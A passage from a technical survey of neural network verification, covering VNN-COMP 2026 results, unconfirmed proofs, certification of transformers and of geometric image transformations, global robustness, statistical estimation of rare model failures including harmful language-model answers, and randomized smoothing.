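| NNV | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
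| nnenum | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the instances. It had also won in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The competition recorded no errors in its answers. Some of the other tools have low totals partly because they didn't enter every benchmark.

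SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that shows how much the advanced methods add. It searches for a counterexample with a gradient attack, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of splitting, because several benchmarks had left out the instances that plain CROWN could prove.

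The oldest benchmark shows how much faster verifiers have become. It consists of 186 instances based on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified these networks, some instances took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per instance.

Some benchmarks also include properties that compare two inputs. One benchmark contains networks that estimate how many records a database query will return, and a larger input should never give a smaller estimate. This is a metamorphic relation, and the verifier has to prove it for every pair of inputs in a region. The benchmark has 194 instances, and α,β-CROWN proved all of them.

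### Wrong answers and unconfirmed proofs

Agate received 955 penalties. Its developer attributes the tool's poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The figures fit this explanation, since 661 of the penalties came from a benchmark of sentence classifiers in which 662 instances really had a counterexample. The same benchmark accounts for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties and 54 of nnenum's 58. A false proof is more dangerous than a corrupted counterexample because someone might rely on it.

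False proofs are also harder to detect than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition doesn't require tools to submit their proofs in a form that others can check. When two tools disagree, the organizers accept the claimed violation only if its counterexample is valid. A tool therefore loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise, the proof is counted as correct.

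SobolBox evaluates a network at many points spread across the region, searches near those with the highest and lowest outputs, and reports a proof if it finds no violation of the property. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. The competition still credited it with 204 proofs and penalized it only twice. On a benchmark of image generators, it received credit for nine proofs, while no other tool had more than eight.

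A result on *vision transformers*, image models built on the same attention mechanism as language models, is also doubtful. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, whereas α,β-CROWN reported 123 and Vibecheck 111. ACT was much weaker than both on most other benchmarks. On the SAT ReLU problems, for example, it proved only 1 of the 50 true properties, while the other two tools proved all 50. The vision transformer benchmark would be unlikely to expose false proofs, because its designers had removed nearly all the instances in which a strong attack could find a counterexample. ACT may have been right on all 200, but this can't be confirmed from the competition results.

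The benchmarks SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench address this problem directly. SAT ReLU has known answers, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples deliberately hidden from the usual attacks. α,β-CROWN's only penalty came from SoundnessBench, which α,β-CROWN's own developers had designed. A more general remedy would be to have every tool output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal.

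### Why size doesn't measure difficulty

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and the largest network in the competition. It proved only 61.5% of the instances for the vision transformers, which had just two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. The transformers account for 77 of the 209 instances it failed to solve.

One reason is the size of the region. Some of the VGGNet16 specifications let just one pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 input values vary. If few inputs change, or each changes only slightly, most neurons stay either always on or always off throughout the region. The verifier can then treat nearly the whole network as a linear formula, however many parameters it has.

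How a network is trained also affects verification. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. The next table gives percentages for two networks with the same wide, seven-layer design for CIFAR-10. The radius is the most each pixel value could change, as a share of its full range.

| Radius | Right on the original image | Proved right for every image within the radius | Ran out of time |
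|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| 8/255 | 57.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 |

The verifier ran out of time about eleven times as often on the smaller region. This is probably because training for the larger radius forces a network to rely on simpler features, which leaves fewer unstable neurons but also makes the network much less accurate. Both networks have the same number of parameters, so parameter count can't explain the difference.

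A network can become harder to verify without any change in its behavior. The Relusplitter tool rewrites a network as an equivalent one with more unstable neurons. On the benchmark of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, but SuperSimple proved only 28 of the 96 true properties.

The number of parameters does affect how much memory verification needs. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain that standard implementations of interval propagation and CROWN must hold all of a network's weights, and the coefficients of all the lines, on a single graphics processor. They adapted two methods from the training of large models to spread this data over several processors. The extra memory lets a verifier calculate bounds for a larger network, but it doesn't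 make the bounds tighter.

### Proofs about language models

Attention is difficult to bound because it multiplies numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the network computes x times x. Interval propagation gives a range of −1 to 1, even though a square is never negative. Linear bounds can also be loose. If x and y each lie between 0 and 1, the best linear bounds on their product allow anything from 0 to 0.5 when both are 0.5, although the true value is 0.25.

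Splitting also helps less with products than with ReLUs. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so a single split makes its linear bounds exact. A product is curved throughout the region, so each split reduces the error without eliminating it. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) proposes linear bounds for these products that a verifier can adjust to each problem, much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes.

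One way around the difficulty is to verify a small classifier that receives its input from a language model. The competition's safeNLP benchmark does this for tasks such as recognizing when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Its designers altered each sentence in several ways, from misspelling words to rewording it completely. They used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, then drew the smallest box containing all of them. The classifier had to give the same answer everywhere in the box. Both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

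These boxes aren't guaranteed to cover combinations of changes. If a box contains a misspelled version and a reworded version of a sentence, a version with both changes may still fall outside it, and the proof then doesn't apply to that version. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be inputs that could never occur.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies a complete language model, GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters. For a given text, the method tries to show that the model's choice of next token stays the same under any small shift in the numbers that represent the text. This requires showing that the chosen token outscores every other token in a vocabulary of 50,257. For shifts within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 20 of the 50 texts tested.

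The method falls slightly short of a proof because it multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. A sound bound wouldn't need this adjustment. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the texts, but attacks changed the model's choice in two certified cases. With a factor of 2, attacks overturned none of the certificates, though an attack can always miss a counterexample.

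Stricter results cover smaller parts of a model. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) bounds the output of one attention head in GPT-2, along a single direction, for every permitted input. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 heads. According to the paper, nobody has established how quickly the error of the usual line and zonotope methods shrinks on transformers as the region gets smaller. The developers of NeuralSAT are also working on verifying whole models, and Ladner and colleagues list a 2026 proposal of theirs, ZonoGPT, for representing sets of values inside large GPT models.

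Even a sound certificate for the next token would cover only one step of an answer. A model that writes 100 tokens chooses a token 100 times, and each choice depends on the text so far. To prove that the whole answer stays the same, a verifier would need to establish a positive margin at every step. If it returned "unknown" at any step, the rest of the answer would be unproved.

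## Proofs that cover several transformations at once

One proof might show that a model withstands every rotation up to 10°, and another that it withstands every change in brightness up to 20%. Together they don't show that it withstands an image that is both rotated and brightened. The possible combinations form a rectangle, with the angle along one side and the change in brightness along the other. The rotation proof covers only the edge where the brightness is unchanged, and the brightness proof covers only the edge where the image isn't rotated, but a proof for the combination must cover the whole rectangle.

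The toy model with a score of 1.5 − a − b fails in this way. Its score is at least 0.5 along both edges, so a verifier can prove both single-change properties, but the score is −0.5 at the far corner. Proving the property for every pair of changes leaves the same gap for three changes. Three changes form a cube, and proofs for all three pairs cover only three of its faces. The model with a score of 2.5 − a − b − c is right everywhere on those faces and wrong at the far corner.

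A certificate for small pixel noise around the clean image doesn't cover the same noise added to a brightened or rotated image. Suppose the certificate covers every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightening the image by 0.1 takes it outside that region, and adding noise of up to 0.03 can't bring it back. Enlarging the region to contain every brightened or rotated image would probably make the proof fail. A small rotation can turn a pixel at the edge of a pen stroke from black to white, so the region would have to allow almost any value there. It would then contain many images that no rotation produces, and the model probably misclassifies some of them.

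### Turning the changes into inputs

A better way is to use the strengths of the changes as the network's inputs. This is easy for brightness and contrast. If p is a pixel's original value, α the contrast and β the shift in brightness, the new value is αp + β. The original image is fixed, so this formula is linear in α and β, and the verifier can put it in front of the network as an extra layer. The enlarged network has two inputs, α and β, and a box over them contains every combination of brightness and contrast.

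The extra layer also preserves how the pixels change together. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.2 and 0.6, and the model relies on their difference. A brightness shift of up to 0.1 changes both equally, so the difference stays at 0.4. A verifier given only each pixel's range, 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.7, would have to allow for any difference between 0.2 and 0.6.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) describes an early tool of this kind, Semantify-NN, which adds the parameters of rotations, shifts and color changes to the network so that ordinary verifiers can handle the result. But for geometric changes, the bounds are often too loose to prove anything, because a rotated pixel depends on the angle in a complicated way.

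*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses an extra layer to combine blur with independent noise on each pixel. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbors, using a grid of weights called a kernel. The blurred image is linear in the weights, so each weight can be an input. The noise adds one input per pixel. For a digit image with 784 pixels and a five-by-five kernel, that makes 809 inputs.

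They tried this on five image classifiers with 270,000 to 3.8 million parameters, allowing 30 seconds per proof. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results for 300 cases of horizontal motion blur. The noise changes a pixel by up to 0.04.

| Permitted changes | Proved | Counterexample found | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard blur at any strength | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Any kernel within set limits | 135 | 120 | 45 |
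| Any such kernel, noise on half the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 |
| Any such kernel, noise on every pixel | 50 | 206 | 44 |

The second and fourth rows differ only in the noise, so comparing them shows whether a model proved safe against blur alone stays safe when noise is added. Without noise, 165 cases had no proof. With noise, 206 had a counterexample, so in at least 41 of these the model had been proved safe against every permitted kernel without noise. Some of these may not be joint failures, because noise alone might have caused them and the table has no row for it.

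The first and second rows are harder to compare. The limits apply to each weight separately, so the weights don't have to add up to 1 as they do in an ordinary blur. Duong and colleagues give an example that covers blur at every angle from 0° to 45°, with 11 weights that can each range from 0 to 0.2. Five weights of 0.2 make an ordinary blur, but if all 11 were 0.2, they would add up to 2.2 and more than double the brightness. Some of the extra counterexamples may therefore come from brightening.

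The layer adds the noise after the blur. For an ordinary blur, the same proof also covers noise added before the blur, because averaging can't increase the largest noise value. When the weights add up to more than 1, blurring can amplify the noise beyond its limit, and those images would need a separate proof.

### Bounding each pixel under rotation

For rotation, shearing, scaling and shifting, the more successful methods compute bounds in advance on how each pixel's value can vary. The simplest bound is a fixed range. DeepG, an earlier method, improves on this with one straight line above the curve of the pixel's true value as the transformation changes, and one below. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses several lines on each side.

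Take a pixel that a white pen stroke crosses as the image turns. Its value rises from 0 to 1 halfway through the rotation and then falls back to 0. A single line above this curve has to reach 1 at the midpoint, so the best pair of straight lines encloses the whole square between 0 and 1. Two lines above the curve, one rising and one falling, follow it exactly and halve the enclosed area. Batten and colleagues find the lines as follows:

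1. Sample some values of the transformation's parameters and calculate the pixel's value at each.
2. Split the parameter range into parts. For each part, fit a line that stays below all the samples and as close as possible to those in that part.
3. Calculate how far the lines could rise above the true curve between samples.
4. Lower the lines by that amount, so that they are valid everywhere.
5. Do the same for the upper bound and for every other pixel, and pass all the bounds to a verifier.

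The third step turns the samples into a proof using a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast a function can change. Suppose the gap between a line and the curve can change by at most 0.2 per degree, and the samples are 0.1 degrees apart. Every angle is then within 0.05 degrees of a sample, so the line can cross the curve by at most 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Where this limit is too large, the method splits the range and recalculates it.

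Batten and colleagues tested single transformations on 50 images of handwritten digits, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. The next table shows the percentage of images proved safe for a network with two convolutional layers.

| Change | Limit | One line on each side | Two lines on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 10° | 20 | 48 |
| Shearing | 0.2 | 18 | 50 |
| Scaling | 1.3 | 0 | 10 |
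| Shifting | 0.15 | 0 | 32 |

The benefit depended on the network. For a two-layer fully connected network, extra lines raised the rate for 5° rotations only from 26% to 28%, because the pixel curves are nearly straight over such a small range. For a six-layer one, neither method proved more than 2% of the images safe under any of the changes.

Their one test of a combination used a larger network on CIFAR-10 and very small ranges, with a 2° rotation and a 2% shear. The network classified 68.5% of the images correctly. DeepG had proved 54.2% of the images safe, and the new method proved 66.0%, nearly all of those classified correctly. Most of the improvement came from a stronger verifier, since single lines with the same verifier reached 65.0%.

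### Moving the camera

When a camera turns or moves, a square sign may appear narrower at one end. Rotating, shearing or scaling a flat image can't reproduce this change in perspective. A *homography* is the formula that relates two views of a flat surface. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to perspective changes in images of flat objects such as road signs and runways.

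Suppose the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ. Let φ be a pixel's angle from the center of the view, f the focal length and x the central column of the image. The pixel then shows whatever was originally in column

x + f × tan(φ + ψ)

The tangent grows without limit as its angle approaches 90°, so no Lipschitz constant exists there. Durand and colleagues therefore had to check that the permitted turns stay well away from that point. In their tests, this became a problem at turns of 72° or more, but the camera turned by only 5°. Their calculation was also up to 89% faster than the original method on small rotations.

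They used 100 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the percentage of images proved safe.

| Camera movement | Range | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | up to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch | up to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw | up to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward | up to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | up to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | up to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

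The verifier ran out of time on 178 of the traffic-sign runs, so some of those images may be safe. The two movements with the highest rates for CIFAR-10, roll and sideways motion, amount to an ordinary rotation and shear, which networks are often trained on. Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could prove only 16% of its test images safe when the camera moved by 10 cm, and 1% when the camera turned by 1°.

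Their formula accepts all six camera movements together, but each test varied only one. The results therefore don't cover combined movements, even though a camera on a real aircraft turns and moves at the same time.

### The cost of splitting

Bounds on a pixel get looser as the range of a transformation widens. The share of digit images that Durand and colleagues proved safe fell from 76% for rotations of up to 1° to 25% for up to 5° and zero for up to 10°. Some of this drop comes from images that the model does get wrong, and some may come from looser bounds. The usual remedy for loose bounds is to split the range into smaller intervals.

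Verifying a model interval by interval takes little computation when there is only one parameter. Batten and colleagues covered a 30° rotation with ten intervals of 3°. With several parameters, the verifier needs a proof for every combination of intervals, so three parameters with 100 intervals each make 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 subproblems. A covering array can't reduce this number, because any combination the verifier skips might contain a failure.

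For the rotation with shear, Batten and colleagues split both ranges in half. The four subproblems took 205 seconds in total, or about 51 seconds each. At that rate, a million subproblems would take more than a year and a half for a single image. Smaller subproblems are usually easier, but each one still needs new bounds for every pixel and another run of the verifier.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of subproblems because they remain useful over wider intervals. With three parameters, doubling the width of each interval cuts the number of subproblems to an eighth, and making each interval ten times as wide cuts it from a million to 1,000. Batten and colleagues' extra lines have a similar effect to splitting but take less computation. Their method solves a few small linear programs for each extra line, then runs the verifier once on the whole range.

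Branch and bound splits only the regions that are still unproved. This saves a lot of computation when the difficult images are all in one small part of the parameter space, but little when the bounds are loose everywhere.

### Different changes to different objects

All of these methods apply the same change to the whole image, but objects in a real scene move separately. Estornell and colleagues handle this for controllers that steer a simulated machine using images of it. One of their machines, Acrobot, has two linked arms. The first turns by an angle θ₁. The second turns by its own angle θ₂, and its base moves with the end of the first.

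The verifier starts from a range for each angle, for example 45° to 50° for θ₁ and 10° to 13° for θ₂. It uses DeepG to bound the pixels of each arm separately, then layers the two sets of bounds over the background to get bounds for the full picture. It then calculates which commands the controller could give for any picture within those bounds and which positions the machine could reach by following them. These positions are the starting range for the next step. If none of the ranges includes a dangerous position, no combination of starting angles can lead to one within the period covered.

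Each controller was a fully connected network with six layers, and the images were up to 100 by 100 pixels. At the largest size, bounding the picture for one step took 26 seconds for Acrobot and 4 seconds for a single pendulum. The ranges widened with each step, especially for Acrobot's second arm, so the proofs were informative only several steps ahead.

The method needs an exact model of how the machine moves and how each part appears in the picture. A simulator provides this model, but it isn't available for a photograph of a street.

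### Proofs over whole ranges of inputs

When the inputs are measurements instead of pixels, a specification doesn't need a starting example. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. One of the standard properties concerns a distant, slow intruder. If the other aircraft is at least about 56,000 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed limit. (In these networks, a low score marks good advice.)

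This property covers every combination of distance, direction, heading and speeds within the stated ranges. For a model that estimates how long an engine will last, an engineer could similarly require the predicted life to be under 200 hours whenever temperature and vibration are both in their warning ranges, whatever the other readings are. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition's format can join several such ranges with "or", so one specification can cover a region that isn't a single box.

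Rules like these suit models with a few meaningful inputs. An expert can say what a temperature range means, and a verifier can split it into smaller ranges. If every pixel in a photograph is given a range, most of the images those ranges allow are meaningless noise, and nobody can write down the pixel ranges that make up "a pedestrian in fog".

### Global robustness

Another kind of property covers all inputs by comparing them with one another. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use this definition of *global robustness*, for any two inputs y and y′ in a given box:

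if ‖y − y′‖ ≤ ε, then |N(y) − N(y′)| ≤ δ

Here N is one of the network's outputs, and the first condition means that no input value differs by more than ε. For a car's cruise control, this would mean that similar traffic conditions anywhere in the permitted range never lead to very different commands.

The verifier has to analyze two runs of the network together, because bounding each run separately loses the fact that the inputs are close. Suppose a neuron's output ranges from 0 to 1 across the box. Given only that range, the outputs in the two runs could differ by as much as 1. But if the input to its ReLU differs by at most 0.1 between the runs, so does its output, because ReLU never increases a difference.

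Fukuda and colleagues track these differences through the network and split the problem by whether a difference is positive or negative. Their method solved more of 817 test problems, including some with the ACAS Xu networks, than splitting on the neurons of each run did. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, track differences with zonotopes. They report that the best earlier tool for their version of the property could handle 15 ReLU neurons, while theirs handles layers of 500, or six layers of 50.

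Calculating one Lipschitz constant for the whole network takes less computation. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) uses a limit L on how fast the margin between two classes can change as the input moves. If an image's margin is larger than L × d, no change that moves the image by a distance of d or less can reverse the order of those classes. The certifier calculates L once and can then check any output almost instantly.

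This is one case where the limits for separate changes can be added. Brightening a 784-pixel image by 0.01 moves it by a distance of 0.28 (the square root of 784 × 0.01²), and noise of up to 0.01 per pixel moves it by at most 0.28. Both together move it by at most 0.56, so with L = 2, a margin above 1.12 is enough. Even a slight rotation can move an image a long way by this measure, which would require a larger margin than most images have.

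A useful classifier cannot give the same answer for every pair of similar inputs, because some inputs lie at the boundary between two classes. VHAGaR, the tool Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) present in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, therefore looks for the smallest δ such that a given change never alters the class of any input that the model classifies with a confidence margin of at least δ. For example, if a model's margin for "day" is the average pixel value minus 0.5, darkening an image by up to 0.1 can change the answer only if the margin is 0.1 or less.

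VHAGaR encodes two copies of the network for a mixed-integer solver, which tightens upper and lower bounds on δ for up to three hours. The next table gives the final bounds for three networks, averaged over pairs of classes, as percentages of the highest margin that any input can produce.

| Network | Most confident image in the dataset | Brightness up to 0.1 | Noise up to 0.05 | Rotation by 10° |
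|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 550 neurons | 30 | 15–22 | 23–44 | 80–81 |
| Digits, 2,077 neurons | 42 | 9–13 | 25 | 79 |
| Clothing, 550 neurons | 46 | 17–52 | 30–59 | 89 |

The brightness guarantee covers the digit images that the model classifies more confidently. The rotation guarantee covers practically no real image, because it requires a margin about twice that of the most confidently classified image in the dataset. But when Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen rotated the images in the datasets, the highest margin among those whose class changed was only 11% to 15%. The requirement is much higher because of inputs outside the dataset, many of which probably don't look like anything a camera would record. The definition includes every possible grid of pixels, and excluding the meaningless ones would require a formal description of a meaningful image, which generally doesn't exist.

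## Statistical guarantees from sampled combinations

Proofs over several transformations are still limited to small models or narrow ranges, but sampling works with any model that a tester can run. The tester draws inputs at random, checks the answers and calculates from the results how high the failure rate could be.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all inputs. The chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

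(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

*Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula in reverse to calculate how many tests must pass, with no failures, to support a given bound on the failure rate. A bound of 10% takes 29 passes, 1% takes 299 and 0.1% takes 2,995. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.16%, and getting back to 0.1% takes about 4,700 tests in total, with no second failure.

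The 95% describes how often the method works, assuming a single attempt. A model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% passes all 3,000 tests about 5% of the time. If a company tests 20 such models, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and it would be wrong to conclude from the bound that this model's failure rate is below 0.1%. Repairing a model until it passes the same 3,000 tests also invalidates the bound, because the tests have then influenced the model.

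The tests must also be independent draws from the inputs the model will receive in use. Suppose a tester makes 3,000 tests by altering 300 photographs in ten ways each. If a photograph that fails under one change tends to fail under all ten, the tester has in effect drawn only 300 samples, and the bound is closer to 1%.

Finally, the judge has to detect wrong answers. If a grading model misses half of them at random, finding no errors in 3,000 tests limits only the rate of errors the model catches, so the bound on the total error rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

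### Rare combinations and covering arrays

A model can have a low overall failure rate and still fail every time on a particular combination of inputs. If fog, low sun and a wet lens occur together in one driving image out of 10,000, the chance that 3,000 random tests include this combination is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. Failing on every such image would add only 0.01 percentage points to the model's failure rate, so the 0.1% bound could still be correct. But a system that processes a million images a day would fail on about 100 of them because of this combination.

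If a combination appears in 1 of every 10,000 images, about 30,000 random tests give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Showing with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than 10% of images containing the combination requires testing 29 of them without a failure, which takes roughly 290,000 random tests.

A covering array includes combinations even if they are rare in use. Suppose ten changes occur independently, each in 1% of inputs. Any given three occur together in one in a million inputs, but the 13-test array described earlier applies every three together at least once. Passing all 13 tests cannot be used to estimate the failure rate in use, because most of the tests contain several changes at once and real inputs rarely do. Even if the 13 tests had been drawn at random from real inputs, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 21%.

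A tester can combine the two methods by running each of the array's 13 rows on 299 randomly chosen images, for a total of 3,887 runs. If no run fails, each row has a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The bound applies only to the row's exact configuration, so a triple of changes could still cause failures when the other seven factors have different levels. To get an overall failure rate, the tester would also need to know how often each configuration occurs in use and average the failure rates using those frequencies as weights.

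### Estimating failures too rare to sample

*Multi-level splitting* estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. Kahn and Harris described the technique in 1951, and Webb and colleagues brought it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). It needs a score that shows how close each input comes to causing a failure, such as the model's margin:

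1. Draw random inputs and calculate the margin for each.
2. Choose a level that a fair share of them fall below, such as a tenth, and record that share.
3. Discard the other inputs. Copy the remaining ones and alter each copy at random, rejecting any alteration that takes it back above the level.
4. Repeat with lower and lower levels until the level reaches zero, where the model fails.
5. Multiply the recorded shares.

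In the toy model with a score of 1.5 − a − b, half of all random strengths bring the score down to 0.5 or less, and a quarter of those bring it down to zero or less, which gives the failure rate of 1/8 stated earlier. If a failure takes six levels and a tenth of the inputs at each level pass it, the probability of failure is one in a million. With 1,000 inputs per level, splitting estimates this probability using 6,000 inputs, plus the runs needed to check the alterations. Plain sampling would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

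Splitting works well when damage accumulates, because each added change lowers the margin a little. It fails on the earlier toy model whose score drops suddenly once all three strengths pass 0.9, because it has no intermediate levels to use.

*Importance sampling* instead draws the dangerous inputs more often than they occur in use, then weights each failure by p(x)/q(x) to correct for this, where p is the input's probability in use and q its probability in the test. Suppose the fog combination makes up one in 10,000 inputs in use, but the tester puts it into half of 1,000 tests. Each failure on it then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If the model fails 100 of those 500 tests and none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 50,000.

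The method goes wrong when the test distribution rarely produces a failure that matters, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. For example, a failure might occur once in 1,000 inputs in use but once in 100,000 under the test distribution. About 99% of runs with 1,000 samples would contain no example of it and give an estimate of zero. In the remaining 1%, each example would have a weight of 100, so the estimate would be at least 10%. The estimates would average to the correct 0.1%, but no individual estimate would be close to it.

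As a precaution, testers can draw samples from a mixture of several distributions, a method *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes under the name umbrella sampling. If half the samples come from the distribution in use, no sample's importance weight can exceed 2. This prevents a single sampled failure from distorting the estimate, although the tester may still miss the failure entirely.

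### Rare failures of language models

Rare failures of language models matter when the models are used at a large scale. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that with a billion people running agents all the time, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen often.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested importance sampling on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. For most requests, 1,000 importance samples gave nearly the same estimated rate of harmful answers as 10,000 ordinary samples. This comparison can't check the estimates for the rarest failures, because 10,000 ordinary samples have only a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers.

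Importance sampling usually requires training a second model to produce the dangerous answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a method related to splitting. The original model writes many answers at once, pausing at intervals. At each pause, the method uses signals from inside the model to estimate which unfinished answers are most likely to turn harmful, and allocates more of the sampling budget to those. In experiments on safety tasks, this gave more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling.

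These methods measure the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt. Testing combinations of inputs instead requires estimating how often randomly drawn prompts trigger a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does this for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using splitting with levels that adapt to the scores. In the rarest cases, importance sampling over prompts often found no prompt that triggered the output and so returned an estimate of zero, which an engineer could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

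### Majority votes over noisy copies

All the methods so far estimate how often a model fails. *Randomized smoothing* instead replaces the model with a new one and uses sampling to show that no change within a certain distance of an input alters the new model's answer. The new model in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with the original model, and returns the most common answer.

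The noise on each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The vote stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. If the tester knows only that p_A is at least 0.9, then p_B is at most 0.1, and the formula simplifies to σ × Φ⁻¹(0.9). With σ = 0.5, that is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

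The formula assumes the worst case among models consistent with the votes. Changing the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the model's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to that shift, and the winning class's share falls to Φ(1.28 − distance/σ). With σ = 0.5, the share reaches one half at a distance of 0.64. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius.

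Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared changes to the pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows one pixel value to change by up to 0.64, or all 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet image to change by less than 0.002 each. The certificate therefore covers every pattern of tiny pixel changes but almost no visible change in brightness.

The tester can't know p_A exactly and has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to calculate a lower bound on p_A. They set the confidence at 99.9% for each image, so the method has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. If the lower bound is not above one half, it gives no certificate. (They decided against using splitting to save samples, because Webb and colleagues' technique appeared to lack a formal guarantee of this kind.)

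The zero-failure bound also limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same class, the tester can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n). The largest possible radius is therefore about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies and about 3.8σ with 100,000, so using a hundred times as many copies increases it by about half.

A larger σ extends the radius but makes the images harder to recognize. On ImageNet, the best model for a radius of 0.5 was right on 67% of unaltered images and certifiably right on 49%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. The underlying models had been trained on noisy images, and most of the votes would be unreliable without that training.

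The certificate covers only the voting procedure, as *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness, also notes. An engineer who certifies the vote and then deploys the original model to save time has no guarantee. The vote can use fewer copies, but the procedure must then decline to answer when the vote is close. Cohen and colleagues' method declined to answer on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies per image, and on 1% with 10,000 copies.

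### Smoothing over transformations

A tester can certify visible changes, such as blur, by randomizing the strength of the change instead of the pixels. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certifies blur by taking a vote over copies of the image blurred by random amounts. This works because two blurs in a row equal one larger blur. Their squared radii add, so a blur of radius 3 followed by one of radius 4 equals a blur of radius 5. If someone blurs the image before the model receives it, the random blurs become somewhat larger, and the mathematics of shifting noise applies again.

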